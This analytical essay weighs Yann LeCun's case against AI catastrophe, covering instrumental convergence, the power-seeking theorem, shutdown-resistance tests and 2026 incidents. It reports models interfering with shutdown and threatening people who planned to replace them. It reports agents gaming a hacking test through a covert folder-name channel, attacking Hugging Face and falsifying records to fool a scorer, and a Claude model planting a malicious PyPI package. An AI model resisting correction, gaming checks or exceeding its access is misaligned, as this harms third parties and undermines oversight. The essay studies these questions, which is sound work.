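The replacement is at a much earlier stage. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (Destrade, Bounou and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, reports that the ability of his preferred type of world model to support planning "remains limited", and shows an improvement on simple control tasks. *VJEPA* (2026) describes his full design, which would plan at several levels of detail at once, as a blueprint with no concrete training objective or learning algorithm.

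According to 박, LeCun said in Seoul that developers can fine-tune LLMs not to give dangerous answers. 金融界 reports him saying at the same event that users can get around a model's safety limits with specially written prompts, and that fine-tuning alone can hardly constrain what it does. The first remark sounds like a retreat from "intrinsically unsafe", though it is compatible with the second if he meant that tuning prevents most dangerous answers but not all. He similarly told Manyika that developers can tune a model for common questions, but that there is always a "long tail" of others. Preventing most bad answers makes a chatbot much better, but it offers little reassurance if a single failure could be catastrophic.

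### People who want to do harm

Even a perfectly obedient AI could obey someone who wants to kill people. LeCun told The Hub that people have worried about this since the first tool, and have always had countermeasures. He argued that the good side will have more powerful AI because it has more people and money. He pointed out that social media companies already use AI to remove terrorist propaganda. In his slides he promised that any evil AI would be inferior to "the Good Guys' AI police". In Seoul he said that AI may come to favour cybersecurity defenders, who have more resources than attackers and can openly share what they learn.

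But having the better AI may not be enough if attack is easier than defence. LeCun's argument is strongest for software, where a defender who finds a flaw can send a fix to millions of computers. Pandemics are harder to defend against. An attacker has to make and release a virus only once, while defenders have to detect it, develop a vaccine, manufacture billions of doses and distribute them. AI could speed up the design of the vaccine far more than its delivery. Removing propaganda is a poor comparison because a platform can miss 1% of it and still do well, but one missed virus could be a disaster.

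LeCun also wants the basic models to be open to everyone, because he thinks it is too dangerous for a few companies to control them. This would give attackers the same models as the defenders. The defenders would still have more computers and people, but not better models. In *Munk AI debate*, Byrnes adds that good AI can stop bad AI only if somebody knows how to build a powerful AI that stays good, and nobody does yet if he is right about the cost module.

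These objections show that LeCun can't dismiss the danger just by comparing the two sides' resources. But causing extinction is much harder than killing millions of people, and the objections don't show that a malicious user could do it.

### Whether people would stop

LeCun's last safeguard is that people won't build AI if they can't make it safe. Besides nuclear-powered cars, he cited Project Orion to The Hub, an American plan for a nuclear-powered rocket. Orion is a less helpful precedent than it looks, because no one was making large profits from it and its engineers weren't free to decide for themselves whether to build it. The rocket would have flown by setting off nuclear bombs behind itself, and a 1963 treaty banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and in space.

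He also argues that nobody has an incentive to build dangerous machines, because nobody will want them. Tegmark replies, in his own interview with The Hub, that competition can push people into using systems they would rather avoid. He says companies that refuse to let AI make decisions will lose to companies that allow it, and that the same is true of armies.

Somebody also has to recognise the danger in time. In June 2026 LeCun said that blocking an AI because you think it is dangerous is medieval obscurantism (Alcolea 2026, *Yann LeCun, padrino de la IA*). This needn't contradict what he said in 2023, because he doesn't think today's models are dangerous. But the people best placed to stop a dangerous system would probably have to act while others still disagreed about the danger, and they would face the same accusation.

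Events at OpenAI in 2026 partly support LeCun. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the company had shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, and the Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a pause in the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Many pessimists would not have expected a company in a fierce commercial race to give up a release and halt its most important work for safety reasons.

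But OpenAI had already built the model it shelved. Withholding a model protects the public from many dangers, but not from a system that could escape from the lab. The 11-day pause began only after the research model had got online.

In October, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It also wasn't confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

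LeCun would agree with much of this. He said in Seoul that current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity, and he has never claimed that LLMs are safe by design. But METR's finding fits badly with the turbojet analogy. Engineers made jet engines more powerful and safer at the same time, whereas Anthropic's models are safe mainly because they are still too weak to cause a catastrophe, and each more capable model comes closer to being able to cause one. For LeCun's plan to work, either LLMs have to stop improving before they reach that point or objective-driven AI has to replace them first, and neither had happened by December 2026.

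## Whether intelligence brings a drive to dominate

LeCun's other main argument is that intelligence doesn't bring a drive to dominate. This could reassure people even if the engineering goes worse than he expects, because a badly built machine with no wish to dominate might break things or give wrong answers, but it wouldn't try to take over.

He made this case most fully in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American essay written with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. They define intelligence as the ability to learn and to use what is learned to reach a goal. Intelligence doesn't supply the goal itself. In animals, goals come from natural selection, which built the drive to survive into even the simplest nervous systems. They argue that intelligence no more creates a drive to dominate than horns do. People tend to link the two because our ancestors were often violent primates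 who used their intelligence to gain social rank. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they had no need to develop a survival instinct.

LeCun told The Hub that people have drives for dominance and submission because we are a social species with a hierarchy, like baboons and chimpanzees. He said orangutans don't want to dominate anybody. The essay is more careful, noting that male orangutans occasionally fight over females. It also describes Asian elephants, whose females live in close, cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. The elephants are the better example because males and females are presumably about equally intelligent, so intelligence can't explain why the males fight so much more. The essay suggests that testosterone is a better predictor.

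LeCun also argues from human behaviour, telling The Hub that the smartest people generally aren't the ones who want to be leaders and that international politics offers plenty of examples. He expects people to build machines "to be subservient to us".

Much of this is right. A chess program can beat every human player and do nothing but play chess, and film writers do confuse ability with ambition when they have a computer decide to rule the world because it has become clever enough. The argument is weaker on where a machine's drives come from. LLMs learn from enormous amounts of human writing, much of it about people trying to survive and get ahead, so they could pick up human patterns of behaviour without having evolved. The essay cites Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being, as an example of a goal that people could set. This is an odd choice,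 since many of Asimov's stories are about robots that follow his laws with results nobody intended.

Orangutans are an awkward example too. All three species are critically endangered, largely because people hunt them and clear their forests, and hardly anyone who does so wants to dominate orangutans. Tegmark told The Hub that when people have driven other species extinct, it has usually been a by-product of something else, such as cutting down a rainforest to make money. An AI that relentlessly pursued a goal at odds with ours could drive us extinct in the same way.

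### Fetching the coffee

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, put a similar objection to LeCun in an online discussion in 2019. He imagined a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Somebody might switch the robot off before it gets there, but the robot can disable that person first. If it chooses the plan most likely to deliver the coffee, it will disable the person however small the chance of being switched off, even without hatred, fear of death or a desire for power.

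Suppose delivering the coffee is worth 1 point to the robot, and there is a 1% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. Leaving that person alone is then worth 0.99 points on average, while disabling them is worth 1.

LeCun replied that nobody competent would give a powerful machine such a bare objective. Its designers would include safeguards, and if it still misbehaved in unforeseen ways, they would add terms to the objective, much as education and laws shape what people do. In the example, any penalty above 0.01 points for disabling people would stop the robot from doing so.

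This answer works for a coffee robot, which couldn't stop anyone from reprogramming it. But people can correct a more capable system only if it lets them. A robot whose objective is to deliver coffee has the same reason to prevent a correction as to prevent a shutdown, because either would mean it delivers less coffee. LeCun's proposed guardrail of submission to humans is meant to deal with this, but designers would have to get that guardrail right before they could rely on correcting anything else.

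Staying switched on is an instrumental goal for the robot, one it pursues because it helps with another goal. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced systems with very different purposes would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. Bostrom developed this idea in 2012 into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some things are useful for "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, had imagined a machine that turns the whole planet into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics.

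Hinton makes the same argument. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, quotes his warning that AI could turn on us without anyone intending it, because it "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people". In Hinton's account, this desire comes from the AI's task, so a machine could develop it without having a baboon's instincts.

### What the power-seeking theorem proves

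Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized this argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They cite LeCun and Zador's essay for the opposing view that people fear power-seeking machines only because they imagine that machines are like humans.

Their model is a Markov decision process, a standard way of describing an agent that makes a series of choices. It has a finite number of states, a set of actions, and the probability of reaching each state after each action. A reward function represents the agent's goal by giving every state a number. A policy specifies which action the agent takes in each state, and an optimal policy earns as much reward as possible. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count.

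Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent starting there could do, on average, across many different goals:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the total discounted reward that an optimal agent would earn from state s onwards under a given reward function. R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the formula subtracts because the agent is already there and can't affect it. E is the average over reward functions, and the factor in front converts the total into an average per step.

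An agent with more options has more power. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state forever has a power of 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one has a power of 2/3, and one that can choose among three has 3/4.

The theorem concerns whether most goals make it optimal to keep those options open. Not all do, because an agent whose goal was to be switched off would do best by switching itself off. To define "most", Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider every way of shuffling its rewards among the states. Suppose one action leads to everything another action offers, or to an equivalent set of states, and to further options as well. Under some technical conditions, they prove that the action with more options is optimal for at least as many of the shuffled goals as the other.

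Suppose that an agent can end up in any one of ten states and stay there, that one of these states is being switched off, and that only the agent's long-run average reward matters. Its optimal policy is to go to the state with the highest reward. If we shuffle ten different rewards among the states, being switched off gets the highest one in only a tenth of the arrangements, so the optimal policy avoids shutdown in the other nine-tenths. The paper applies this reasoning to Pac-Man. Dying leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open, so most reward functions favour staying alive, even though most of them don't resemble the game's own scoring.

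The model contains no survival instinct, so the theorem refutes the idea that a machine would resist shutdown only if evolution or a designer had given it one. It doesn't show that trained AI systems resist shutdown. It applies to optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely, and the shutdown result is for agents that weigh distant rewards as heavily as immediate ones. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal. They expect their main conclusions to hold more widely but haven't proved it. Training a system on a reward function also doesn't necessarily make that function its goal. A robot rewarded for fetching coffee may have learned only a route to the kitchen, and never consider the off switch.

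A sceptic can also object to counting all the shuffled goals equally, because designers don't choose goals at random. Most possible strings of letters are gibberish, but we can't infer from this that most library books are. Turner and colleagues accept this, and reply that it may still be hard to specify a goal that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Russell's robot example supports their reply, since fetching coffee is a sensible goal. But the theorem doesn't give the probability that a real system would resist shutdown, let alone kill everyone. Turner and colleagues say they don't yet understand formally when an agent that seeks power will take it away from others.

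### Whether models accept shutdown

Since 2025, researchers have published tests of whether language models accept being shut down or replaced. Typically, the model is working on a task when it learns that someone is about to switch it off. Models have often complied, but some have interfered with the shutdown mechanism, and in invented office scenarios some have threatened the person planning to replace them.

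Some researchers regard a model's resistance to being shut down as an early form of self-preservation. Others blame confusing instructions, because the model had orders to finish its task and nothing made it clear that a shutdown took priority. Clearer instructions have removed the resistance in some tests but not all.

Which explanation is right matters less to LeCun's argument than it might seem. A model that blocks its own shutdown because it was told to finish a task is acting like Russell's robot, and it needs no survival instinct to do so. But where a clearer instruction is enough to prevent this behavior, LeCun can fairly say that the instruction is the kind of correction he proposed in 2019.

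### The break-in at Hugging Face

The break-in of July 2026 is better evidence in one respect, because nobody had designed the situation to tempt the agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) traces the break-in to a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of data, known as a flag, and OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Some had received impossible tasks by mistake. While looking for a way to cheat, these agents noticed that all the agents shared a software repository, and that they could leave messages there as the names of new folders.

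About 1,200 agents communicated in this way, sending over 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could produce the right answer without solving the task. But they had concluded from the paper describing ExploitGym that an automated scorer would read the records of their work and reject a flag obtained by the wrong method. They began looking for ways to fool the scorer, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI wasn't using any such check, so the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the flags they already had.

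METR used an AI model to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. About 60% of them mainly wanted to understand the scorer or get its code, and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. METR didn't have time to check these classifications carefully, but nothing in its account suggests that the agents wanted to rule over anyone.

The agents also did not behave as though they had a strong survival instinct. Many risked ending their own runs to get information for the others. In one experiment, an agent had to bring down its own target program, which would almost certainly make it fail its task. Another agent told it to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath", and it went ahead. An agent with a very large remaining budget agreed to end its run early for a similar experiment, reasoning that the sacrifice was "rational". A human-like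 drive to stay alive would have made such cooperation much harder.

Other findings fit LeCun's view less well. Of the 100 agents, 66 also showed a broader interest in getting credentials or infrastructure that they could share. Agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's software repository, although METR doesn't know whether they used it. Omohundro and Bostrom predicted this sort of acquisition, and it arose simply from trying to pass a test. The agents also generally tended to help their "peers", which their tasks hadn't called for. LeCun's claim that machines will have only the drives we build into them is true only if it includes drives their makers built in unintentionally.

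Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some expressed ethical doubts. Occasionally these doubts changed what the agents did. When one agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first obeyed. Usually the doubts had no effect. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and no agent did so. Agents also worked on falsifying the records of their actions, but nearly always to deceive the automated scorer rather than people.

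### Anthropic's four incidents

In September, Anthropic (2026) published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems. The models were doing hacking exercises and were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

The case that worried Anthropic most involved the model Claude Mythos 5. It decided to plant a malicious package on PyPI, a public site that supplies most of the software people install for Python. It needed an account to do this, the account required an email address, and it tried to get a phone number to set up the email. To buy the number, it tried to use credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency. When this failed, it found a free email service that PyPI hadn't blocked. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used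 credentials from one of them to get into a real security company's database. Money and accounts were useful to it only as steps towards finishing the exercise, as the theory of instrumental goals would predict.

In July, Anthropic said that the models appeared to attack real targets because they thought they were in a simulation, but it withdrew that explanation in September. When its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original record, with stronger evidence that the internet was real, the model behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and had been reckless about the harm it might do. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. It attacked much less often when researchers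 added clues that the attack was unauthorised.

Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence, no coordination with other agents and no goals beyond the assigned task. It was judging its own products, though it has agreed to let METR investigate independently. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. The improvement suggests that developers can reduce such behaviour, as LeCun expects, but a 30% failure rate is far from the reliability of a jet engine. These figures may not predict real-world behaviour, because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

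### LeCun's response to the incidents

LeCun told Forlini that the agents in the recent incidents were doing "exactly what they've been asked to do", and blamed badly designed sandboxes. He is right that better isolation would have prevented a great deal. Anthropic believes its four incidents wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

But OpenAI had asked each agent only to exploit one program through one flaw, not to attack Hugging Face, and many of the agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. LeCun's description is accurate only in the sense that the agents were trying to score well on the test. If that is what he means, he concedes Russell's point, because Russell's robot also pursues the objective it was given, and it disables somebody while fetching the coffee.

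These agents did harm without showing any wish to rule, which fits both LeCun's expectation that machines would have no such wish and Russell and Hinton's expectation that machines would do harm without one. The absence of a drive to dominate is therefore much less reassuring than LeCun suggests, because it makes extinction unlikely only if AI would need that drive to cause it.

These incidents still fall far short of human extinction. The agents were trying to pass tests, and killing everybody wouldn't have helped them. To cause extinction, a system would need a goal that people stood in the way of and the ability to remove them. METR's investigation didn't cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, so we can learn little from the incidents about how likely such a goal is. 박 reports that in Seoul, LeCun dismissed an AI takeover as science fiction. His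 point there that current AI isn't smart enough is separate from the argument about baboons and orangutans, and it will get weaker as AI becomes more capable.
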